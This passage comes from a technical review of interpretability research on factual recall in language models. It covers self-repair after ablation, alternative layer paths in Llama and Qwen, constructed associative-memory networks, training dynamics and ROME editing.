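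Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer counteracted it more as it grew and less as it shrank, nearly linearly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the direction of the missing output, especially in early layers. The next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. They suggest that one layer may produce several candidate features and the next may remove the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this.

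If a layer normally reverses part of the previous layer's output, removing the previous layer leaves it without that output to reverse. The ablation can then do less damage than the removed layer's direct contribution would suggest, even if no other component takes over its function. This mechanism cannot explain every case of self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, which has the best-known backup heads.

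### How repair changes with model size

Gupta and colleagues used the same name-completion task to compare repair in Pythia models of different sizes. They removed heads that together contributed about 0.8 logits to the right name's lead. They then repeated the removal while holding other heads at their original outputs. The table shows results for five of the six models.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss when all later parts can react | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
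|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative loss means the correct name's lead grew. The two smallest models recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the two largest recovered only about a third.

Weaker suppression in the 12B model explains much of this difference. Heads that suppress the leading name lower its lead by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the 12B model can recover less by reducing suppression. Preventing backup heads from reacting in the 12B model still raises the loss from 0.58 to 0.88.

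In the 2.8B model, holding both kinds of head fixed produces a loss twice as large as the contribution removed. The removed heads must also have affected the answer through later components, so even their direct contribution understates their importance.

Gupta and colleagues removed the ten most important heads from GPT-2 XL and measured what made up for the loss. Of the 0.97 logits restored, 0.51 came from the remaining heads and MLP layers, 0.32 from reduced suppression, and 0.14 from normalisation.

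Self-repair can also occur when heads are damaged but still active. Gupta and colleagues stored the attention weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54. The researchers deliberately used a poor rounding method, so this result does not predict how well compressed models perform in practice.

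### Applying the results to facts

Most of the evidence about individual backup heads comes from name completion, where the answer, such as "Mary", is in the prompt. Any head that attends to the name and copies it can replace a name mover. In factual recall, a head may extract "Italy" from the tokens of "Colosseum". Because "Italy" is not in the prompt, a later head can replace that head only if its weights extract the same attribute from the same subject.

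Some facts may have backup heads, since Geva and colleagues often saw more than one attention layer in GPT-2 rank the answer first. But heads that already contribute to an answer count as backups only if some of them contribute more after others are removed.

McGrath and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of self-repair on facts. The 70% self-repair they measured in a seven-billion-parameter model is about twice the share Gupta and colleagues measured for names in Pythia-6.9B, though the comparison is loose because the models, tasks and ablated components all differ. Ahmad and colleagues' experiment uses factual statements, but a model can judge "The Colosseum is in Italy" without having to produce "Italy". Their core neurons carry information about the model's judgment, and the counterweights to those neurons may play no part in recalling countries.

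Repair also often failed on facts when Niwa and colleagues removed the information that relation-sensitive heads read from the subject. That test covered 10% of all heads at once, so it may have disabled many potential backups too. The direct-path cuts in Pythia-2.8b prevented repair, so they provide no evidence about whether it works on facts.

Gong and colleagues' method could be applied to the heads that Chughtai and colleagues identified. An experimenter could remove the subject heads for "is in the country of" from Pythia-2.8b and look for heads whose importance grows. Blocking those heads' attention to the subject tokens would show whether they read the country from those tokens. If the model still gave the right answer but no heads had grown in importance, the experimenter would have to check whether other components suppressed the answer less, and how much the contributions that were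 already present could account for.

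## Alternative layer paths for the same fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B

Backup heads take over late in the computation, mostly at the final position. Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy earlier, while the layers are still processing the subject's tokens. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), choosing prompts whose answer is a single token that the model predicts correctly. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", whose answer is "German".

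### Locking the subject's vectors

Locking copies the subject's vectors from one layer into every higher layer. The higher layers still process the other tokens, but whenever they read from "Angela Merkel" they get the same vectors. If the model still answers "German", it can recall the fact without processing the subject beyond the copied layer. In the published illustration, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which locking still yields "German". Locking before that makes the model output a generic word such as "The".

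Counting from 0, the earliest such layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, although some facts took until layer 15 or even 20. Subject enrichment therefore usually reaches the requested fact in the first quarter of the model. Causal tracing points to a similar region. *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing facts, places recall in Llama-3.1-8B in MLP layers 2 to 8, with a peak at layer 4.

Facts that depend on a date may take more layers to recall. Niwa and colleagues copied the vector at the subject's last token between two runs that differed only in the year. In all four of their models, including Llama-3.1-8B, copying it in the middle layers shifted the answer most.

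### Isolating a few layers

Locking shows where processing can stop, but some of the layers below that point may also be unnecessary. To find out which, Hochman and colleagues use a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". The second subject is always of the same kind as the first and has the same number of tokens. To test whether layers 4 and 8 are enough on their own, they change the vectors at the subject's tokens as follows:

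1. Layer 4 receives Merkel's embeddings, which no layer has processed.
2. Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
3. Layers 0 to 3 and 5 to 7 receive the vectors from the Bill Gates run.
4. The layers above 8 continue from the output of layer 8.

The third step makes the test strict because later tokens can attend to the subject in any layer, and in the skipped layers they can get information only about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name or to pass on information about her.

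A greedy search chooses the layers, starting from the embeddings and looking for the highest layer that can receive them directly while the model still answers correctly. In the illustration, the model still answers "German" after a jump to layer 4 but answers "English" after a jump to layer 5, so the search picks layer 4. From there it jumps to layer 8. The search stops when locking the subject at the last chosen layer gives the right answer. For 32 layers, this takes a few hundred trials at most.

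Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, meaning that removing any of its layers would lose the answer. A minimal path is not necessarily the shortest path, and a fact can have several minimal paths.

The search for the primary path can use only the layers up to and including the one found by locking, while the search for an alternative path can use the whole model. The table gives the averages.

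| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length, including the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The repeated 7.97 for Qwen looks like a copying error, but the arithmetic supports it. Layer numbers start at 0 and the embedding counts as one step, so

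path length = last layer + 2 − layers skipped

The formula gives 7.97 + 2 − 2.0 = 7.97 for Qwen and 4.61 + 2 − 0.7 = 5.91 for Llama. It matches the reported values except for Qwen's alternative paths, where it gives 9.66 instead of 10.47.

In Llama, 33.1% of primary paths skip at least one layer before their end, and these paths skip about two layers each. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer. The paper's title calls factual retrieval "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen better than Llama.

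A layer on the path need not store any of the fact. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it may only prepare the subject's vector for a later lookup, or convert the result into a form that other tokens can read. A skipped layer may also normally contribute to the answer. The search checks only whether "German" is still the top answer, so it may skip some layers that strengthen "German" but aren't needed to keep it on top.

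### A different path for four facts in five

The second search found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths are longer and end much deeper, near layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. Their length may be partly due to the search method, which makes each jump as long as possible but does not minimise the number of layers.

Two paths count as "different" here if they are not identical. They can still share layers, and damage to a shared layer could disable both, so the 80% figure does not measure how many facts have two independent copies. Overall, though, the alternative paths rely on much deeper layers than the primary ones.

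Hochman and colleagues also joined the first steps of a fact's primary path to the last steps of its alternative path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary path uses layers 4 and 8 and the alternative uses 6, 11 and 14. One hybrid would use 4, 11 and 14. For this hybrid to work, layer 11 would have to be able to use the output of layer 4 as well as that of layer 6. At least one new hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, so one layer in the primary path may do the work of several in the alternative. No hybrid worked for about two-thirds of the prompts, so the layers are not freely interchangeable.

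Models can also skip layers in other tasks. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for sequences of layers that solve maths problems in four models, including Qwen3-8B. For 71.9% of the problems that the models already solved, a shorter sequence also worked. One reason may be that each layer adds to the residual stream, so skipping one leaves the output of earlier layers in place.

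Li and colleagues' results also show a danger of searching for layer sequences that produce a known answer. Qwen3-8B normally solved 42.3% of the easiest problems, but it solved 67.1% when they searched for layers to skip on each problem. Many of the successful sequences therefore answered problems that the intact model had got wrong. Finding a sequence that gives the right answer is weak evidence that the model normally computes the answer that way.

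Hochman and colleagues' search is partly protected against this, because the vectors in the skipped layers favour a wrong answer, "English". But the search would still count a common answer that happened to be correct, and it has not been checked against invented people.

### Why the finished vector often fails on its own

Locking a layer leaves Merkel's own vectors in the layers below it, so locking does not show that the last vector on the path contains everything the model needs from the subject. Four further tests changed what the other tokens could read at the subject. The table shows how often the model then failed to give the right answer, with "Gates" standing for whichever second subject the test used.

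| Vectors at the subject's tokens | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal path, then Gates in all higher layers | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Gates in all lower layers, then the finished vector | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Finished vector in the path layers and all higher layers, Gates in the skipped layers | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
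| Finished vector in every layer | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The first row shows that the other tokens still need information from the subject after the path ends. The effect is so large partly because the replacement vectors add support for a different answer as well as removing support for the right one.

In the second row, the finished vector alone fails in 44.5% of Llama's primary cases, probably because later tokens also attend to the subject before the path ends. In the Merkel prompt, the word "is" can attend to "Merkel" in every layer. If the lower layers contain Gates, "is" receives information about him before Merkel's finished vector appears. Hochman and colleagues conclude that these cases also require the intermediate vectors along the path.

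Interference from Gates cannot explain all the failures. In the last row, Gates's vectors are gone, but Llama still fails 37% of the time, and Qwen does worse than it did with Gates's vectors in the lower layers. The early layers normally work with less processed vectors, so their attention heads may be unable to use fully processed ones.

Hochman and colleagues also tested what each path layer passes to other tokens. They gave the layer Gates's vector as input but replaced its output at the subject with the correct one. The path then continued as before, but the other tokens could read only Gates's vector in that layer. In Llama, 50.1% of primary paths and 80.6% of alternative paths needed at least one layer to pass on information about the real subject, compared with 63.8% and 82.4% in Qwen. Llama's primary paths that needed this transfer averaged 7.4 in length, compared with 4.4 for the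 others.

About 15% of all paths needed the transfer as early as layer 0, before the model should have been able to look up the fact. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this. The later tokens may need information about the name itself, or the kind of thing it refers to, before they can use the fact.

They also tested whether the model identifies the subject at some point along a path. They inserted the vector from the subject's last token into another prompt and checked whether the model wrote out the subject's full name. It did so for at least one layer in only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The models can therefore recall a fact without first producing a vector from which this method can read the name, though the vector might still identify the subject in another form.

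### How the filler changes the path

The greedy search can miss other combinations of layers, and it used only two upper limits, the locked layer and the top of the model. It is therefore reasonable to treat the result as a lower bound on the number of layer sets that can produce an answer under these interventions, but the model may use fewer routes in ordinary runs.

A repeat of the search used a different filler. Each skipped layer received Merkel's vectors, in the state they had reached on the path so far, instead of Gates's. Primary paths barely changed, with an average length of 5.88 in Llama and 7.92 in Qwen. Their end points also stayed almost the same, at 4.65 and 8.02, but this was expected because locking limits how deep the paths can go.

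Alternative paths were similar in length but ended deeper, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Llama's use of layers 27 to 30 rose from 1–3% of paths to 9–15%. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information from Gates forces the model to compute the answer earlier, and that without it the greedy search delays the computation. The depth of an alternative path is partly a result of the experiment, so it isn't evidence of where the model keeps a second copy of the fact.

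### Does the model use the second path?

Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model uses the alternative path in an ordinary run. By contrast, Niwa and colleagues found two routes for the year that can each operate even when the other has not failed.

One reason for doubt is that isolated layers receive unusual inputs. For example, a middle layer may receive embeddings that no earlier layer has processed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce vectors outside a model's normal range. These vectors can activate hidden pathways that give the expected answer but that the model does not normally use.

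How often this happens seems to depend on the model and the intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted inactive pathways in four models to develop a test for such cases. The test limits each later neuron to the values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention, trained to avoid the directions that normally carry the relevant information.

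Those experiments concerned grammar and pronouns, and none of them skipped layers. Researchers could apply the same test to Merkel's alternative path. If "German" disappeared when neurons were kept within their normal ranges, the path would probably be a product of the intervention. If "German" remained, the result would be less clear, because the test often misses pathways where each neuron is within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

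Later parts of the model may also help an alternative path succeed. The search controls only the subject's tokens, so attention heads and MLP layers at the final position can still respond to the vectors they receive and might make up for incomplete enrichment.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, provide evidence that the final position can do this for newly learned facts. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as which actors appeared together in a made-up film. They ran the original models but switched to the fine-tuned weights at selected tokens. To recall the co-star, it was enough in some cases to use the new weights only at the first actor's name, and in others only at the last token, even though the original weights had processed the name. Using the new weights in both places restored nearly all of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while using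 them at all the other tokens instead restored almost none.

### Editing a fact away from where tracing finds it

Alternative paths may help explain a puzzle about editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J knows. They traced each fact and then edited it with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. If tracing found where a fact is stored, edits there should work best.

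Tracing results did not predict whether editing a fact would succeed. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The mismatch is smaller in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success across layers in two models that fill in masked words, and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. These correlations are across layers, whereas the correlation of −0.13 is across facts within one layer. Tracing could therefore find a good general region for edits without showing where to edit a particular fact.

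Tracing a single fact can also give inconsistent results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works by changing a necessary step in processing the subject, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. Suppose layer 4 puts Merkel's name into a form that layer 8 uses to look up "German". An edit to layer 4 could make layer 8 produce "French", even if layer 4 contains no information about her language. Tracing might point to layer 8 instead.

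They did not test this proposal by editing either model, and it does not easily explain why late edits work. In GPT-J, ROME scored above 96% at every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, including layers 21 and 25 of 28. If GPT-J finishes processing the subject as early as Llama and Qwen do, no necessary step remains in those two layers.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They note that this would be surprising, since rearranging a model's layers usually does great damage. It is less surprising given the alternative and hybrid paths, where different layers can process the same subject and lead to the same answer.

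Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer another explanation, in which the edit activates a dormant pathway. Suppose an MLP layer's internal vector has two perpendicular directions of length 1. Direction d differs between the Merkel and Gates prompts but has no effect on the output. Direction h can change the output but has the same value in both prompts. If an experimenter copies the vector's value from one prompt to the other along the direction midway between d and h, the vector changes by

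(Δ/2)(d + h)

where Δ is the difference between the prompts along d. The answer can now change through h, although h played no part in distinguishing Merkel from Gates in the original runs. Makelov and colleagues show that edits like ROME's are approximately equivalent to this kind of copying, so they can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Their own experiments show that training an intervention to have a large effect can by itself make one part of a vector appear more influential than the whole.

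To help decide between these explanations, an experimenter could compare, for each fact, an edit to one layer on its primary path with an edit to a nearby layer that the search had skipped. If Hochman and colleagues are right, the edit on the path should work better. If edits work by overriding other layers or by activating dormant pathways, the two edits should work about equally well.

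## Small trained and constructed networks: why a fact can be stored in several places

Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers of a model could store the same fact. This is hard to check in a large model, because nobody can read facts directly off its weights. But in a single-layer network, researchers can choose every weight by hand and prove that the network recalls every fact. Two papers construct such networks, which between them store facts in attention heads, an MLP layer and the subject's embedding.

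### Storing facts as a sum of matrices

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a matrix W that turns a subject's vector e into a vector close to the direction u of its answer. All of these vectors have length 1 and random directions. One fact takes the form of an outer product, u eᵀ, which is a square grid of numbers. Each entry is one coordinate of u multiplied by one coordinate of e. To store two facts, we add their grids:

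W = u_Italy e_Colosseumᵀ + u_Spain e_Alhambraᵀ

Multiplying W by the Colosseum's vector retrieves its country:

W e_Colosseum = (e_Colosseum · e_Colosseum) u_Italy + (e_Alhambra · e_Colosseum) u_Spain

The first dot product is 1. Suppose the second is 0.1, and the directions of Italy and Spain also have a dot product of 0.1. The output is then u_Italy + 0.1 u_Spain, which gives Italy a score of 1.01 and Spain a score of 0.2.

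As the number of facts grows, these small overlaps add up. Perpendicular vectors would avoid them, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d perpendicular vectors, so W could hold only d facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random vectors W can hold nearly d² facts, or about one per entry, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Their proof also shows that the right answer scores higher than any given wrong answer by 1 on average. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, the standard deviation of this difference is about 0.15, so a wrong answer almost never scores highest. With 100,000 facts it is about 0.45, and errors become common. Each fact changes nearly every entry of W, so even in this simple memory no single weight stores "Italy".

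An MLP layer can store facts in the same way, and its capacity is again roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Its nonlinear neurons let it behave as if it raised each overlap between subjects to a power. An overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 when cubed, so other facts interfere less. The result for the single matrix assumes that no two subjects share an answer, which the MLP result does not require. If many buildings are in Italy, for example, the matrix's capacity may fall to about d facts.

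### Attention heads or the MLP layer

Nichani and colleagues then build a network with one attention layer and one MLP layer. It receives a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and must output the answer. They prove that it can recall every fact in two ways.

In one version, the attention heads hold the facts. The head responsible for the Colosseum attends to that token and promotes everything true of it, such as Italy, Rome and ruins. Another head attends to "country" and promotes Italy, Spain and Egypt. Ideally, Italy gets one point from each head and every other word gets at most one in total. Overlaps between vectors can change each head's contribution by up to 0.2, so Italy scores at least 1.6 and any other word scores at most 1.4. The number of attention parameters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, provided no relation has more possible answers than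 there are relations.

These are hand-written versions of the subject and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues described in Pythia-2.8b. As in the divisibility example, the network needs both parts. Without the relation heads, Italy is roughly tied with Rome and ruins, and without the subject heads, it is roughly tied with Spain and Egypt.

In the other version, the attention heads only find the subject and the relation and add their vectors together. The MLP layer stores all the facts and maps each sum to its answer.

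To test whether trained networks can make the same trade, Nichani and colleagues trained networks of many shapes on random facts. The largest number of facts a network could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. They also trained networks on one fixed set of 1,024 facts. More attention parameters could make up for fewer MLP parameters, and vice versa, as long as enough attention remained to pick out the subject and the relation.

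These experiments measured accuracy and did not locate individual facts. They show that either part can provide the capacity, but not how a trained network with enough capacity in both divides the facts between them. The network might store some facts in each part, or both parts might contribute to the score of a single fact.

Nichani and colleagues prove that any system that stores random facts needs a minimum number of bits, which grows with the number of facts. Keeping complete copies in two separate parts of a network would need twice that minimum, so a network close to its storage limit can divide its facts among its parts but cannot duplicate them all.

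### Facts in the subject's own embedding

Nichani and colleagues keep the embeddings random in their main results, but trainable embeddings can hold the facts instead. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues construct a network that stores facts this way.

They give each attribute a code, which is a list of +1s and −1s. The Colosseum's embedding is a stack of codes with one block for each relation, such as the code for Italy in the "country" block and the code for Rome in the "city" block. The relation's embedding contains only a number that identifies the block. Attention adds the two embeddings, and the MLP layer applies this rule to every entry v in every block:

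output = max(v − f, 0) − max(−v − f, 0)

The value f is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for all the others. When f is 0, entries of +1 and −1 stay unchanged. When f is 2, they become 0, so only the code for Italy remains. The MLP layer contains no facts about buildings, so it would work equally well with a different set of facts in the embeddings.

Attention heads can also select the right block without an MLP layer. In this version, each relation has its own head. The "country" head attends to the Colosseum only if the relation in the prompt is "country", and then copies the country block. For any other relation, it attends to the relation token, whose blocks contain only zeros, and adds nothing. The relation therefore steers attention, as Geva and colleagues proposed for real models. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a deeper version with two heads in each layer. The first layer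 copies all the blocks, and each later layer deletes half of those that remain. Sixteen relations therefore need either 16 heads in one layer or ten heads over five layers.

The embeddings can be short. With N subjects and R relations, the MLP version needs 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions, which is 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 dimensions. The facts still take up space, because every subject needs its own embedding.

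Selection also solves a problem that adding fixed contributions cannot. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris. If the subject and the relation each make a fixed contribution, "born in" must favour Warsaw over Paris more strongly than "worked in" does. For a scientist who was born in Paris and worked in Warsaw, "worked in" must favour Warsaw more strongly. These requirements contradict each other, so a purely additive network gets at least one of the four answers wrong. Nichani and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving each relation its own set of answers, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues let relations share answers. A language model that recalls such facts correctly must combine subject and relation nonlinearly somewhere, even if much of the answer's score comes from addition.

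The table compares the four main constructions.

| Construction | Where the facts are | How the network picks the answer | Effect of removing a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, attention | Matrices of the attention heads | Adds contributions from subject and relation | Without the relation heads, the subject's attributes are roughly tied |
| Nichani and colleagues, MLP | MLP weights | Looks up each pair of subject and relation | Without the MLP layer, the facts are gone |
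| Ravfogel and colleagues, MLP | Subject embeddings | MLP layer passes on one block | Without the MLP layer, the facts remain but the network cannot select one |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, attention | Subject embeddings | One head per relation copies one block | Without one head, answers for one relation are missing |

Removing the MLP layer ruins recall in both MLP versions, although the layer stores the facts in only one of them. An ablation that ruins recall therefore shows that the model depends on the component, but not that the component stores the fact.

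### What trained networks do

Ravfogel and colleagues trained single-layer networks on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to recall all the facts for every number of relations they tried, up to 16. When they froze the subject embeddings at random values, the network could still recall the facts for 16 relations but needed 512 dimensions. The frozen embeddings contain no facts, so the network must have stored the facts in its other weights. This is good evidence that the task does not determine where a fact is stored, since the same type of network stored the same facts in different places.

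Further tests showed that the trainable networks work much like the hand-built version with an MLP. In large enough networks, a linear map could read each attribute almost perfectly from the embeddings of subjects it had not been fitted on. With frozen embeddings, the map did no better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues also froze the trained MLP layer, invented a new set of facts and calculated subject embeddings to encode them. The network recalled many of the new facts without further training, so its MLP layer had learned a general way of selecting attributes.

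The networks' mistakes also fit this account. With 16 relations and only 48 dimensions, a trainable network answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave an attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. For a real building, this would be like answering "Rome" when asked which country it is in. In a frozen network with similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind.

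Evidence from large models is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict an answer's output direction from the vector at the subject's last token. For facts about people in Llama-3.1-8B, the best maps ranked the right answer's first token highest 65% of the time. A large model may not keep these facts in its embedding table, because it has to combine several tokens to recognise most names. Its early layers could instead build the stacked vector from facts in their own weights, and later layers would only select from it.

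The best linear maps for people read layer 28 of 32, but Hochman and colleagues found that the same model can usually answer from the subject's vector at around layer 5. The model apparently doesn't need the attributes in the form that these maps read most easily. The maps show that the vector contains the attributes, but not that later layers use them in this form.

### The relation comes first in training

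The constructions show that a network can divide its work between pathways, but not why training would produce this division. One reason may be the order in which a network learns. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified attention network can learn which answers are typical for each relation before its output depends on the subject. Their proof assumes that subjects greatly outnumber relations, so each relation appears in far more training examples than each subject.

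They also trained such a network on 16 subjects and four relations, with eight possible answers per relation. Its loss started at about 3.5, the value for guessing randomly among all 32 answers. It then stayed for a while at about 2.1, the value for guessing randomly among the eight answers that fit the relation, before falling to zero. At the middle stage, a network prompted for the capital of France would output a random capital. A network with ordinary attention and random embeddings went through a similar stage.

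This explains, with tests in small networks, how a relation-driven contribution can appear before the subject's contribution is added. It fits the finding by Ou and colleagues that subject heads were rare at first when GPT-2 models learned about invented people. It doesn't explain why a large model would use several heads for the same subject.

### How recall components develop in OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues followed a much larger model, OLMo-7B, through training. It first reached 80% accuracy on facts about places and similar categories after 104 billion tokens, but needed 293 billion to reach it on names of authors, directors and chief executives. The researchers suggest that people's names are harder because the training data contains more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to choose between.

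General heads, which contribute to many kinds of tokens, dominated early in training. Their number rose from 94 to 233, and many of the early ones kept this role in the finished model. Over the same period, heads that contribute to the answers for a whole relation rose from 8 to 78, and heads specific to single answers rose from 11 to 99. Early and late layers changed roles often, while layers 10 to 18 were more stable.

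Hakimi and colleagues also found that MLP layers kept their roles more consistently than attention heads did. This would make sense if MLP layers held lasting associations while heads changed how they read those associations. But part of the difference may come from comparing units of different sizes. The model has 1,024 attention heads and only 32 MLP layers, each with thousands of neurons, so an MLP layer can keep the same overall role while the neurons responsible for a particular fact change.

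### Are several shallow circuits easier to learn?

Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to add up evidence from several simple circuits because each one needs few steps. A single deep circuit would have to carry out its steps in the right order, and the later steps would be useless until the earlier ones worked. But a head that promotes countries after "country of" improves predictions immediately.

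They add that the side effects of simple circuits increase the training loss very little. A subject head may promote "Rome" as well as "Italy", but if the final logit for "Italy" is 5 higher, "Rome" gets less than 1% of the probability of "Italy". Training therefore does little to stop the head from promoting "Rome".

Chughtai and colleagues point to small networks that solve mathematical tasks additively, but acknowledge that nobody had shown this preference in real language models. The network trained by Nichani and colleagues learned the relation's simple contribution first, which supports part of the idea. But their experiments didn't compare several shallow circuits with one deep circuit, so they don't show that shallow circuits are easier to learn. McGrath and colleagues cite work by Veit and colleagues on image classifiers whose layers are connected by a residual stream. Those classifiers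 behaved like collections of shallower networks, and most of their effective paths were short, but the result doesn't explain why training made them this way.

### Does robustness help during training?

Self-repair is puzzling because a model in ordinary use never loses an attention layer. McGrath and colleagues note that protecting against such a loss seems to waste parameters.

They suggest that training may occasionally break components even without dropout. An update that improves one prediction could damage a head that another prediction depends on, and a model with a backup would be harmed less. They call this "natural dropout" and describe it as conjecture.

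Hakimi and colleagues' results show that components change often enough to make the idea plausible. While OLMo-7B went from 419 billion to 838 billion training tokens, heads switched more than 400 times in each direction between contributing to a single answer and having no role. By then the model had reached 80% accuracy on both groups of facts. However, many of these switches may be small movements across the threshold that defines a role. Hakimi and colleagues also did not test whether backup heads took over when another head changed, or whether models with backups learned faster.

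Dropout may also affect different kinds of compensation differently. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or the Phi models, and suspect that dropout is the reason. If a layer's output sometimes disappears during training, the next layer may not be able to learn to cancel it reliably. This explanation is uncertain because it rests on only two model families, which also differ from the others in other ways.

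### Do layers refine a prediction step by step?

A third proposal, iterative inference, is that each layer slightly improves the current prediction. If an earlier layer fails to promote "Italy", later layers have more to correct and promote it more strongly. Self-repair would then be a side effect of how the model normally works, and could arise without training the model to handle broken components.

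Rushing and Nanda present preliminary evidence for this proposal but call it speculative. It has more direct support than the other two, because researchers have changed earlier outputs and watched later components respond. One example is the GPT-2 medium head that contributed less when its own output was already present.

Patrawala and colleagues add evidence that models learn such responses. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring layers showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training. Opposition began to appear in the middle layers by 21%, then strengthened and spread to more layers. The architecture was the same throughout, so training must have produced the effect.

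A layer that reverses part of the previous layer's output may be removing a mistake or clearing away information that the model no longer needs, so this opposition doesn't show that each layer brings the prediction closer to the right answer. Patrawala and colleagues found the opposition mainly between adjacent layers. But in the Hydra example, attention layer 20 made up for the loss of attention layer 18, so correction between neighbours does not fully describe that case.

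## Editing and unlearning trials: what happens when one pathway is targeted

Editing corrects a fact in a language model, which only requires the new answer to outscore the old one. Unlearning removes a fact, such as a private person's phone number, and is harder because every pathway to the old answer has to fail. Researchers often judge both by the model's answers, which can change while most of the pathways behind the old answer still work.

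### How ROME overrides a fact

Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to test the conclusion they had drawn from causal tracing. ROME changes a single matrix, W, in a single MLP layer. This matrix turns the activity of the layer's neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

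1. Record the key k, which is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random pieces of preceding text.
2. Search for a value v, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer writes it at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k into v and disturbs other outputs as little as possible.

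The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v − W k)(C⁻¹ k)ᵀ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The matrix C describes which patterns of activity are common in Wikipedia text. The added term is an outer product, the same form in which Nichani and colleagues store one fact in a matrix. For any other pattern of activity q, the layer's output changes by

(v − W k) × (kᵀ C⁻¹ q) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own pattern and close to 0 for patterns that have little in common with it. Causal masking prevents words after the name from affecting k, so the edited layer writes the same new vector whether the prompt then asks for the tower's city, architect or height.

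On false facts such as this one, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases in GPT-2 XL, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. Similar subjects mostly kept their true answers (75.4%, compared with 78.1% before editing). The edits also changed some related output. After an edit that gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine, the model wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine". But the edits work in only one direction. The prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" starts from a different subject, so changing its answer takes a second edit.

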